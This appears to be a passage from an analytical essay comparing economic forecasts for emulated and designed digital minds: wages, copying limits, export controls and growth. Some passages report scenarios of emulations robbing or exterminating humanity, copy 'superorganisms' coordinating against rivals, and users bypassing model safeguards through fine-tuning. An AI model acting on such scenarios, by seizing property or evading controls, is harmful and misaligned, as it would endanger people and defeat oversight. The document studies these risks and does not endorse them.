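| 304 | Emulations may plead mental illness, having no physical illness to plead | No: they would not make excuses | Humanlike motives |
| 336 | Humans live off their property, as retirees do | Basically right, if emulations are robot-like | Secure property rights |
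| 336 | Few humans can earn wages | Agrees | Substitution, cheap computing, competition |
| 336 | Redistribution among retired humans does little harm to incentives | Humans would tax emulations, which would do harm | Substitution |
| 336 | Humans can watch fast events but not take part | Chief executives take part without following the details | Serial speed |
| 336 | Humans' share of total wealth shrinks | No: humans would own the emulations and everything else | Digital minds that own property |

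Caplan admitted he didn't quite know how to score the exercise, but lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90% to 80%. His main complaint was that Hanson's premises about what emulations want are "implausible and crucial".

Hanson did his own count in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four passages that he thought Caplan had misread, declined to judge or disputed only over the use of a word. Of the other 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, which makes the book 63% wrong in Caplan's judgment. Six of the rejections came from the belief that emulations would be like robots, and without them Hanson puts the figure at 31%. That figure treats those six passages as correct. If we leave them out, Caplan rejected six of 13, or 46%.

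Sorting the passages gives a different result from either score. Seven of the 23 passages, all on pages 241 and 304, depend on humanlike motives. Twelve rest on premises that could hold for both kinds of mind, two depend on who may own what, and two are too vague to sort. Caplan is therefore right that motives are crucial to the pages about clans and identity, but most of his objections on the other three pages don't concern motives. He thinks several of the forecasts that could hold for both kinds of mind are wrong. For example, he rejects the forecast of larger cities because telecommuting has not produced them. Hanson replies that virtual reality would be a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person at short distances, and that fast emulations would need to stay close to avoid delays.

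The link between clan size and market share still holds if "clan" is replaced with "copies of one template". Caplan dismisses the link because docile emulations would not form clans, but the argument depends only on the number of copies. If a job occupies ten million digital workers and copies of one template do 30% of the work, three million copies of that template must be running. The same is true of a language model, whatever its copies feel about each other. The passage on the same page about clan plans as a comfort does not hold even when reworded this way.

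Five pages are a very small sample, and passages on one page tend to share a subject. If the generator had picked another page like 304 instead of page 189, 12 of the 23 passages would have needed humanlike motives, not seven. The sample also missed three of the book's six parts, including the chapters on hardware, cooling and buildings, where motives matter little. Caplan was also judging a book he had already attacked, against his own view of how emulations would behave. Hanson wanted the academic consensus as the standard and asked for other economists' views, but his recount has the same weakness as Caplan's score because he was defending his own work.

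### Humans as retirees

Hanson's main forecast about people who are never scanned is that few of them will earn wages in competition with emulations, except by serving other humans (p. 336 of the book). In Gizmodo, he says most humans would need other assets, such as shares, property or patents, and those without them might depend on charity. Charity from emulations might mainly be a chance to become an emulation. As a group, though, humans would own everything at the start, and their investments would grow with the economy, so they could become very rich. Hanson still expects their share of all wealth to fall, because they would invest less well than emulations and spend more of what they earned.

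Hanson argues that emulations would have reasons not to seize what humans own, just as we have reasons not to kill retirees for their savings. We refrain partly because we have ties to retirees and partly because killing them would threaten the laws and markets on which everyone else relies. Emulations would have similar ties to humans and would eventually retire too. In the 2026 interview he applied the argument to AI in general. If some AIs proposed to seize humans' property, the other AIs would have to wonder who was next. This argument works only while AIs and humans share courts, markets and government, because AIs that lived apart under their own institutions could rob humans with much less risk to themselves.

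The newer version requires less of the minds involved. They must own something and want to keep it, but they need not care about any human. It could therefore hold for designed minds with property, but would have little bearing on minds that own nothing.

Caplan attacked the forecast with arithmetic. If each generation of emulations has a probability p of robbing humanity, the probability that it happens within n generations is

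1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Emulations would live through millennia in a human year. Caplan supposed a risk of 0.5% per generation and arrived at about 40% per human year, which implies roughly a hundred generations. But at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a human year contains only 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk falls to 18%. Both figures also rest on a constant risk per generation, but Caplan expects it to rise as emulations develop an identity and social circles of their own.

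Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what came after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two. He and Caplan debated again that October, and Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented on Econlib (2016) that he had meant at most 30%. They disagree less about the size of the danger than the tone of their exchange suggests.

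Caplan thinks people would be safe among robot-like minds and in great danger among humanlike ones. But a designed mind could lack human motives and still have aims of its own, and his reassurance does not cover that case. Alexander expects inhuman minds but still accepts Hanson's case that ordinary people could live off their investments for a while. All three writers think humans could have a period of rich retirement, though Caplan's version requires docile workers and Hanson's requires workers with something to lose.

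### Hanson's own odds

In the book, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% regardless. Alexander's review gives the second figure as 10%. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised his unconditional estimate to an 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

Hanson raised it after thinking about how long old technologies last. Asphalt has largely replaced gravel on busy roads, but people still walk, build with wood and wear wool. An old technology tends to survive where it has many different uses and its rivals vary in design. Mental work and software are both extremely varied. Human brains have been at a disadvantage because their hardware hardly improves, but emulated brains would run on the same machines as their competitors. Emulations might therefore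 win back jobs that people had lost to other software. Hanson adds that brains are more tightly integrated than ordinary programs, which are quicker to build but also quicker to decay. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will find an insight that lets a single system do nearly everything better than all the others. He believes the book would still be relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

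The first set of figures gives a share of future situations, while the second gives the chance that the book proves useful at all. Hanson's newer claim, as worded, covers a period that begins once emulations are as cheap as the median human worker, so it seems nobody could lose the bet if cheap emulations never came. He also didn't specify what share of world income emulations would have to earn, or how soon.

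The record of detailed forecasts is another reason for caution. Hanson cites as a success the engineer John Watkins, who in 1900 described life a century later, but Alexander found only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins predicted that pictures would be sent instantly across the world, but also that strawberries would be the size of apples and the alphabet would lose C, X and Q. A 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did better over a shorter period. By the figures Hanson gives, it was 80% right about computing and communications and 50% right about other technology.

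Hanson's case for 80% also depends on how much work other software has taken over by the time emulations arrive. In his 2016 book, he assumed that other kinds of AI would then be less than halfway to human abilities. Designed minds are already in wide use while human emulations remain far off, so emulations would probably have to win back far more of their jobs from other software than he expected.

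## The view that law and coordination matter more than the kind of mind

Hanson and Caplan disagreed about what emulations would want, but both assumed that employers could copy whomever they liked. Other writers think this assumption affects the forecasts more than anything about the minds themselves. If nobody limits copying, digital workers, emulated or designed, multiply until an additional one earns barely more than it costs to run. If someone can limit copying, the limit determines how scarce the workers are, and the kind of mind again seems to matter little. On this view, a forecaster should first ask who may make copies and whether anyone can stop everyone else from making them.

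### Many powers or one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this contrast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares a world in which many groups of digital minds compete with one in which a single agency, which he calls a singleton, makes the highest-level decisions.

Bostrom's competitive world tends towards the condition described by the economist Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until most people earn just enough to live. Humans stayed close to that condition for most of their history, and escaped when output began to grow faster than their population could. A population of digital minds could catch up with any rise in output almost at once. Bostrom thinks it could double in minutes and would soon fill all the available hardware.

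Property rights could protect some groups from this. Bostrom imagines groups that own capital and set their own policies on reproduction. If a group's capital grows at rate r and its membership at rate g, then after t years its wealth per member has changed by a factor of

e^((r − g)t)

Suppose every group's capital doubles each year. After ten years, a group that doubles its membership twice a year has 1/1,024 of its original wealth per member, while a group that doubles its membership every two years has 32 times as much as it started with. The slower-growing group stays rich only if nobody can rob it or make it support the other group's copies. Caplan's claim that humans would own all digital minds also depends on this kind of legal protection.

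In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that a universal basic income covering digital minds would soon require limits on copying, because anyone could create more claimants at will. They also suggest that if a party could mass-produce minds that reliably supported it, a democracy would have to regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote.

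These arguments are robust by the sorting test, since they depend only on how fast minds can multiply and who has to pay for them. The case of the singleton is less clear. A singleton could cap the number of copies because it would have no rival to make more, but Bostrom thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad, depending on what the singleton values. If it were itself a digital mind, its kind would matter a great deal, because its values would come either from the person scanned or from its training, and those values could determine the law.

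There are also possibilities between these two worlds. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes an oligopoly of a few AIs in a fairly stable balance, and treats the range from a few AIs to almost infinitely many as a sliding scale. A standard economic model of markets with few sellers, which goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, shows how much the number might matter. Suppose m owners each hold an equally good template and decide separately how many copies to run. The first hour of work is worth a dollars, each further hour is worth slightly less, and a copy costs c an hour to run. If the value of work falls in a straight line, its price settles at

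(a + mc) / (m + 1)

If a is 20 dollars and c is 50 cents, a single owner charges 10.25 dollars an hour. The price falls to 7 dollars with two owners, 2.27 dollars with ten and 69 cents with a hundred. The competition premise therefore holds more closely as the number of owners grows, and it fails altogether if the owners agree to hold back copies.

### Copies that hold back

Hanson's main forecast depends on lineages of copies that compete with each other and keep copying as long as copying is profitable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason to doubt that emulations would behave this way. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

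Shulman first argues that such groups would win in an unregulated market. Their members would accept deletion, so the group could restart rested copies and test changes on thousands of them without resistance. Where wages barely cover running costs, even a small productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware. Emulations that insisted on their own survival could no longer afford to run.

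Some people might already have suitable attitudes. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. He adds that a soldier willing to die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Accepting a thought experiment is very different from accepting daily deletion, but employers would need only a few people willing to accept deletion, since each could be copied any number of times.

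A superorganism could also limit its own numbers. An emulation that copied itself as often as it could would soon drive its own wage down to subsistence, so anyone who pays to develop a better worker has to limit its copying. Patents and copyright might help, but the rewards for piracy would be enormous. A group with stable shared aims could stop copying at the most profitable number without needing a court. It would then behave like the single owner in Cournot's model, and the competition premise would fail even though every member was a copy of a human. This restraint is less profitable if rival lineages have equally good workers.

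Shulman thinks copies could enforce limits on others too. A state could test one loyal emulation thoroughly, staff its police with copies of it, and replace each copy after a short period, before its loyalties could drift. Two states that distrusted each other could send out teams of inspectors made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. To protect each side's secrets, the states could limit the inspectors to short, public messages and regularly reset the team to a saved version. Enough such treaties would amount to a singleton, so on this account competition favours the groups best able to end it.

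The argument does not obviously require emulations. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied it to intelligent software in general. Bostrom likewise says that the members of a superorganism need a common goal but not a common template. To build one from designed minds, engineers would have to know how to give many minds the same goal, and copying alone may not achieve that. Two of the language models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected even when told that the other player was exactly similar.

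Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones. A team is more united than a firm, and a firm more than a nation, which suggests that unity gets harder to maintain as groups grow. He also argued that superorganisms would innovate less. If copies adapt to different tasks, nobody may be able to merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman describes more easily. For example, an emulation could agree, before it was copied, that each copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay to keep running.

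The point about merging is weaker for designed minds because their copies can pool what they learn. Hanson's reply is also a stronger objection to a world-sized superorganism than to restraint in copying. He grants that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and would therefore coordinate a bit better. A lineage that wanted to keep prices up in tax law would need to dominate only that field.

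### Could anyone enforce a limit?

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that a ban would need global and draconian enforcement, and that so would milder laws, such as one that allowed only machine minds "born" with enough wealth to live at leisure. Enforcement would be difficult partly because a successful limit raises the reward for breaking it. The invented machine from the first section costs 50,000 dollars to buy and a dollar an hour to operate, and it runs four minds. If a limit kept the price of each mind's work at 20 dollars an hour, an illegal machine in constant use would earn 79 dollars an hour after expenses and pay for itself in under four weeks. To deter operators, the police would have to find most such machines within a month or threaten a penalty worse than losing the machines.

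Shulman agrees that one country could not maintain a ban on copying alone. If economies could double in weeks, a country that allowed copying might soon be strong enough to impose its will on one that forbade it. In a later interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he imagines that the United States blocks the construction an AI-run economy needs, while the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it. He expects the Emirates to go ahead and stricter countries to loosen their rules in response. The argument applies to both emulated and designed minds, but it is much weaker if growth is slower.

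Bostrom and Shulman say society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether a crime was under way, and discard its memory of everything else. They concede that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

Hanson expects strong security to prevent bootleg copies, which suggests that owners could guard their templates well. This creates a difficulty for his argument, because a government could then order a few known firms to limit their copies, as governments already limit what drug companies may sell, and would not need to search every basement. Hanson could answer that firms would move abroad or cheat, since they guard their templates for profit and would lose money by obeying. That answer supports the "global" part of his claim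 better than the "draconian" part.

Enforcement would probably be easier for emulations than for designed minds. At projected prices, mapping one brain would cost about 86 billion dollars. Few organisations could afford that, and a government could watch them all, even though almost anyone could become a template for an emulation once scanning worked. Developers of designed minds, by contrast, have already published the weights of many models.

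The files also differ in size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human emulation would need at least a petabyte of memory, which would take about three months to copy over the same connection. A security team would have time to notice, although a thief inside the building could carry a petabyte out on a few dozen hard drives.

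Emulations would also be easier to police at first because of the hardware they need, but this advantage may not last. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation that needs a petabyte would fill 12,500 of them. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, it would cost 25,000 dollars an hour to run, in a data centre that would be hard to hide. Few employers would want it at that price. For an emulation to work for 25 dollars an hour, hardware would have to become a thousand times cheaper, and an illegal operator would then need equipment costing about as much as a dozen H100s do today. Unless the savings come only in very large installations, the cheap computing that makes unlimited copying profitable would also make emulations easy to hide.

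Pirated copies might resist the pirates or help them. A pirated emulation would remember being a person with rights and might try to call for help. Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a digital mind to kidnapping. Another emulation might want as many copies of itself as possible and help to smuggle them. Developers could train a designed mind to refuse to run without a licence, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can bypass a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). An emulation's objections might be harder to remove while nobody knows how to edit a brain, but a pirate could instead steal an emulation of someone more willing.

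### Restricted and published models in 2026

Governments have so far dealt only with designed minds, and 2026 had examples of both strong and weak control. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

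One letter was enough because the weights had stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. This counts against Hanson's view that only draconian measures could work, at least where a known firm has the only copies of a template. But the order restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic could still have run as many copies as it liked for its American staff.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that it was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere, which would make it a small-scale example of the pressure Shulman describes. But the broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, so officials may have ended the ban because they had got much of what they wanted.

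Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the opposite case because nobody can recall them, as Özcan and colleagues point out. During 2026 some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press, and Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. An article in Just Security argued that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, users around the world would turn to Chinese models.

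Developers lose control of a digital mind's template once they publish it, but every copy still needs a machine to run on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A government that cannot recall a file might still control the chips or data centres needed to run it at scale.

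We can't tell from either case whether a limit would survive if digital minds could do nearly every job and breaking it were far more profitable. Neither case involved emulations, or copies that campaigned for or against the rules. The officials were worried about security and foreign competition, and none of these measures would have capped the number of copies a model's owner could run.

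## Whether the price of labour falls to the cost of running a mind

Where nothing limits copying, Hanson and many later writers expect the price of digital labour to fall to about the cost of the machines that do it. People often confuse this forecast with two others. One is that human wages will fall, which follows only if digital minds can do the jobs that humans hold. The other is that digital minds will live near subsistence, which follows only if they live on their earnings at all. For example, a translation program might cost a cent a page while court interpreters still earned good money, and the program would consume nothing but electricity.

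### The wage in Hanson's model

Hanson's growth model describes the economy's output with one equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is the economy's yearly output, and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson assumes the exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

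He then splits labour into two parts:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a human. The plus sign expresses the substitution premise that a unit of machine labour adds exactly as much to output as a unit of human labour. Competing employers therefore pay the same for both. Ordinary computers enter the formula by multiplication, so having more of them makes each worker more productive.

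In a competitive market, the wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, or αY/L. While computers are too expensive to replace anyone, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, so pay rises with output per person, as it has in the past.

Suppose computers keep getting cheaper. Let P be the price of a computer that can either do one worker's job or serve as an ordinary computer, and let I be the interest rate that investors demand. Someone who buys the machine gives up interest of I times P each year. The buyer also loses money as newer machines get cheaper, because the old one is then worth less. To be worth buying, the machine has to earn enough each year to cover both:

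wage = (I − growth rate of P) × P

The growth rate of P is negative, so subtracting it adds to the total. If a machine costs 10,000 dollars, the interest rate is 10% and the price halves every two years (a continuous rate of about −35% a year), the machine must earn about 4,500 dollars a year. If machine workers earn more than that, investors buy more of them, and the extra labour pushes the wage down. If they earn less, investors buy ordinary computers instead. The wage settles where both investments pay equally well. As long as the interest rate and the rate of price decline stay constant, the wage is a fixed multiple of P and falls at the same rate. In the example, it would be about 2,200 dollars after two years and 140 after ten.

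Human workers supply the same labour, so their wage falls too. Hanson notes this wage could drop below what a human needs to live on, if machines need less. Human incomes could still rise rapidly, provided humans kept a constant share of the capital.

None of these steps depends on the workers' motives, so the derivation would hold even if they longed for retirement or wanted nothing. But it leaves out electricity and wear, which matter more as hardware gets cheaper. In the first section's example, each mind costs 50 cents an hour, half for the machine and half for operating it. If the machine's price fell to 1/32 of its starting level over ten years and nothing else changed, each mind would still cost 26 cents an hour. For that cost to keep pace with P, engineers would also have to run more minds on the same electricity.

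In a more realistic version, Hanson ranks all jobs by the size of the human advantage over machines. Machines do the jobs below some border and humans do the rest. The human wage is the machine wage multiplied by the human advantage in the border job, so a person who does as much work there as three machines earns three times the machine wage. As machines take over more jobs, the border moves to jobs where humans have a larger advantage. This raises human wages, while falling computer prices lower them. Wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has an upper limit, but they could keep rising if it grows without limit and quickly enough.

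### What an emulation would add to the bill

An emulation may need rest, leisure and a retirement to look forward to, and somebody has to pay for the computing it uses during that time. If a mind costs c an hour to run and spends a fraction w of its time working, each hour of work costs c/w. An emulation that works 12 hours in 24 therefore costs twice as much per working hour as one that never stops. If its retirement lasts as long as its career and runs at the same speed, the cost doubles again. But if hardware prices halve every two years, wages could still fall, and this fourfold cost would only make them reach any given level four years later. Employers could also avoid some of the extra cost by restarting rested copies.

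The kind of mind has a larger effect on how fast the cost of running it falls. At current chip rents, an emulation would cost 25,000 dollars an hour to run. If hardware improvements alone lowered that cost, it would take about 17 years to fall to 25 dollars. A designed mind that started at the same cost and got cheaper by a factor of four each year would take five years.

If emulated and designed minds could both do a job, the cheaper kind would set the wage. An emulation that cost a dollar an hour to run could not pay for its hardware if designed minds did the same job for ten cents. Hanson foresees a similar problem for humans, whose wages may fall below what they need to live. The forecast that holds for both kinds of mind is therefore that the wage for a job falls towards the running cost of the cheapest mind that can do it.

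### Prices and bills

Only designed minds have market prices so far, and how fast those prices are falling depends heavily on what one measures. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running language models to reach a given score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) put the fall at 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

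Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given test score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls this a roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months.

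Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits, but the P in Hanson's model is a cost. Genewein and colleagues therefore use their more cautious figure of a fourfold annual fall in computing cost. The algorithmic part of that figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at open models to control for competition and then divided out the fall in hardware prices. At that rate, the billion-dollar workload would cost about $244,000 after six years and about $1,000 after ten.

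Small errors in the annual rate of improvement compound into large differences over a decade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic part of that rate at a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If hardware also improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, the billion-dollar workload would cost about 230,000 dollars after ten years at the low end of that interval and about nine cents at the high end.

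List prices have fallen more slowly. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These are annual falls by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6, far less than 13. The gap arises because cheap models are much better in 2026 than they were in 2023, so a customer who always buys from the same class gets a more capable model along with a modest discount.

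Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models, the most capable at any time, was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If the work that matters always needs the newest model, the price of digital labour may never fall. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that further progress will depend on giving models more time to think, which costs money at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that hard new tasks are expensive at first, but argues that the price of a given capability then falls quickly. With a 13-fold fall each year, a task that costs 1,000 dollars when a model first manages it costs about six dollars two years later.

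The reply works for jobs with a fixed standard. A bookkeeper competes with the cheapest system that can keep the books, not with the best one on sale. The reply is much weaker for jobs that involve keeping up with an opponent. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. The price of a given level of skill could then collapse while the cost of staying competitive kept rising. Benchmarks are also a rough guide to how well a model can do a job, since a model can pass a chemistry exam without being able to run a laboratory.

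### Charging more than it costs

Investors can drive the wage down to the cost of running a mind only if they are free to add more workers of the same quality. The owner of a secret template can prevent this, and may have to in order to recover the cost of developing it. If development costs T, running a mind costs c per hour, and the owner sells h hours of work before rivals catch up, the hourly price must average at least c + T/h for the owner to break even. For a template that cost a billion dollars to develop, the owner must charge a dollar an hour above the running cost if it sells a billion hours of work, or one cent if it sells a hundred billion.

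The economist Phil Trammell discussed this problem in an interview with Epoch AI. On one theory of growth, innovators need a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret, to justify what they spend on development. Trammell sees signs of the problem among makers of language models. They spend heavily on a better model, but a competitor soon overtakes it and customers quickly switch.

That suggests prices stay above running cost only temporarily. The newest template sells above its running cost, but last year's sells close to it because several firms can now match it. An emulation's owner might keep a lead for longer, because a rival would have to pay for its own scan. But if leads became too short for developers to recover T, they would have less reason to train new templates, which are one source of falling prices.

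Computing may also be scarce for a time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider what happens when machines suddenly become able to do a large block of tasks before anyone has built the computers for it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task humans can.) The first computers earn as much as the people they replace, so the work gets no cheaper at first. As investors add more computers, pay for those tasks falls until no humans do them. The return on computers then falls to that on other capital. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may take a long time. For designed minds it may be fairly short, since Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

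### Human wages when machines can do everything

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek, like Hanson, adds machines and labour into a single total and expects wages to fall as machines accumulate. With Suh, he studies how an economy might reach that point. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of any one holds back output.

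At first, automation raises wages, because people are still scarce and have more machines to work with. But displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks, and eventually labour is no longer scarcer than capital. With the capital stock that Korinek and Suh start from, this would happen once machines could do about 82% of tasks. From then on, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. They simulate four scenarios:

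| Scenario | What machines take over | Human wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Keep rising with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A large block at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

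Whether wages survive in the long run depends on the same condition as in Hanson's line of jobs: some human tasks must always be too complex for machines. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests a limit to how complex human tasks can be. A working emulation would nearly settle the question, because it could do whatever its original could, using a known amount of computing power. For designed minds, the limit remains a conjecture until they can do every human job.

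The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a gentler conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), that under full automation wages stay positive while labour's share of income goes to zero. The paper assumes that enough computing can replicate any kind of work and that the supply of computing grows without bound. An hour of human work can then earn at most the value of the computing that would replace it. Suppose a unit of computing produces two dollars of output and a plumber's hour takes 30 units to replicate. The plumber earns 60 dollars an hour. If the supply of computing grows a hundredfold, output grows about a hundredfold too, but the plumber still earns 60 dollars, which is now a much smaller share of total income.

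In Hanson's model the plumber's wage would keep falling, because Hanson assumes that each additional computer adds less output than the one before, as if something else were in short supply. In Restrepo's model all essential work can expand together, so each new unit of computing adds as much as the last. Korinek and Suh show how much a shortage can matter by adding a resource that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals, and giving it a tenth of income. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25.

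Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they did not, some of them could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and be better off. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations is compatible with this result because the two papers start from different economies. With Korinek and Suh's published numbers, the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, which is what a worker with no capital at all would earn. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing, in which people supply the only scarce input, so his workers have no gains from capital to lose. Real workers depend on tools and buildings that mostly belong to someone else. In the simulated economy, the rent on capital roughly triples, and people who withdrew into the zone could not afford the equipment they used before. Restrepo accepts that his argument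 fails if other finite resources limit output, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

How workers experience the change would depend on what was holding automation back. If it was a shortage of computing power, Restrepo expects people to move gradually out of the automated tasks, with total wages rising throughout. If it was the lack of a method, the wages of a whole occupation can drop suddenly when someone finds one. Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three-quarters in four years.

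People might keep physical jobs longest. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that perception and movement, which are effortless for people, are often harder for machines than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's equations by making physical tasks require far more computing than mental ones. Humans can then keep the physical jobs for a long time, or for ever if the supply of computing has a limit, and labour keeps a positive share of income. The argument applies better to designed minds than to emulations, because an emulation has to run the whole brain whether it is solving equations or climbing stairs. It therefore needs about the same amount of computing for either task, though it would still need a good robot body for physical work.

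A further defence of human wages is that customers may want some services from people. Hanson allows for this in a variation of his model. If buyers always spend a share s of output on work that only humans can do, the human wage is

s × Y / H

and it rises with output per person. Suppose the share going to human labour drops from 25% to 5%. Wages fall to a fifth of what they would have been at that output, but they recover once output per person has grown fivefold, and then keep rising.

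Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human if, for example, an AI matched the best therapists in the world, was available at any hour and knew the patient perfectly. He would treat the "human touch" as a quality that an AI needs extra computing to make up for. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing, but reserving the job of judge for people might become hard to defend if machine judges proved clearly fairer.

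The dispute depends on whether buyers want a human or only want what humans have been best at providing. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, yet people still watch humans play each other. When buyers are paying for the worker to be human, no amount of computing can replace that worker. Therapy and medicine seem less secure, since most patients want above all to get better. Emulations could make the distinction less clear, because a patient who turns down a language model might accept a copy of her old therapist. Demand for humans protects some human wages but does not raise the price of digital labour elsewhere.

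Humans could also earn less than machines. The sum H + U treats an hour of human work as a perfect replacement for an hour of machine work, but people are slow compared with computers and need instructions in words. Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas discusses how hard it is to fit human employees into a machine economy. If machine labour costs 50 cents an hour and waiting for a human costs the employer 60 cents, the human would not be worth hiring even without pay.

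### What the minds would live on

Hanson's model also forecasts consumption per mind. Once digital workers outnumber humans, their population grows much faster than output, so output per mind falls rapidly. This is a fall in living standards only if the workers consume for themselves.

Hanson and Caplan nearly agreed about this in May 2011. Caplan reported on Econlib (2011) that both expected human and machine wages to fall to subsistence, but expected humans to live well off their land, capital and robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who thought that growing populations get richer. But Caplan added that machines without mental states would not consume wages, just as his toaster does not eat bread. Several readers objected that Hanson's robots were emulations, which would have human mental states by assumption.

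The objection shows why this forecast depends on the kind of mind. An emulation that rents its own hardware has little left to spend if its wage falls close to its running cost. When a company owns a language model, any surplus over the cost of electricity and chips goes to the company, so we can't infer from the model's wage how well the model lives. A designed mind might one day have wants and a bank account, but a forecaster would need evidence for both, and the growth model provides none.

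A wage near running cost does not have to mean a miserable life for an emulation. One of Caplan's readers suggested that a digital worker could spend half of each day as emperor of a virtual galaxy, since virtual luxuries would cost so little. Such luxuries might be almost free, but the emulation's brain would need as much computing during leisure as at work. An emulation whose wage only just covered its running costs would struggle to pay for that time off.

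## Whether fast growth follows for both kinds of mind

An economy usually has to wait about twenty years for each new adult worker. If machines can do people's jobs, the economy can add workers as fast as it can build computers. In Hanson's growth model, the one behind his wage forecast, output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Caplan would accept only a few extra percentage points of growth a year. Hanson has also forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, but he bases that figure on economic history rather than the model.

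### The growth equation

When growth is steady, output in the model grows at the rate

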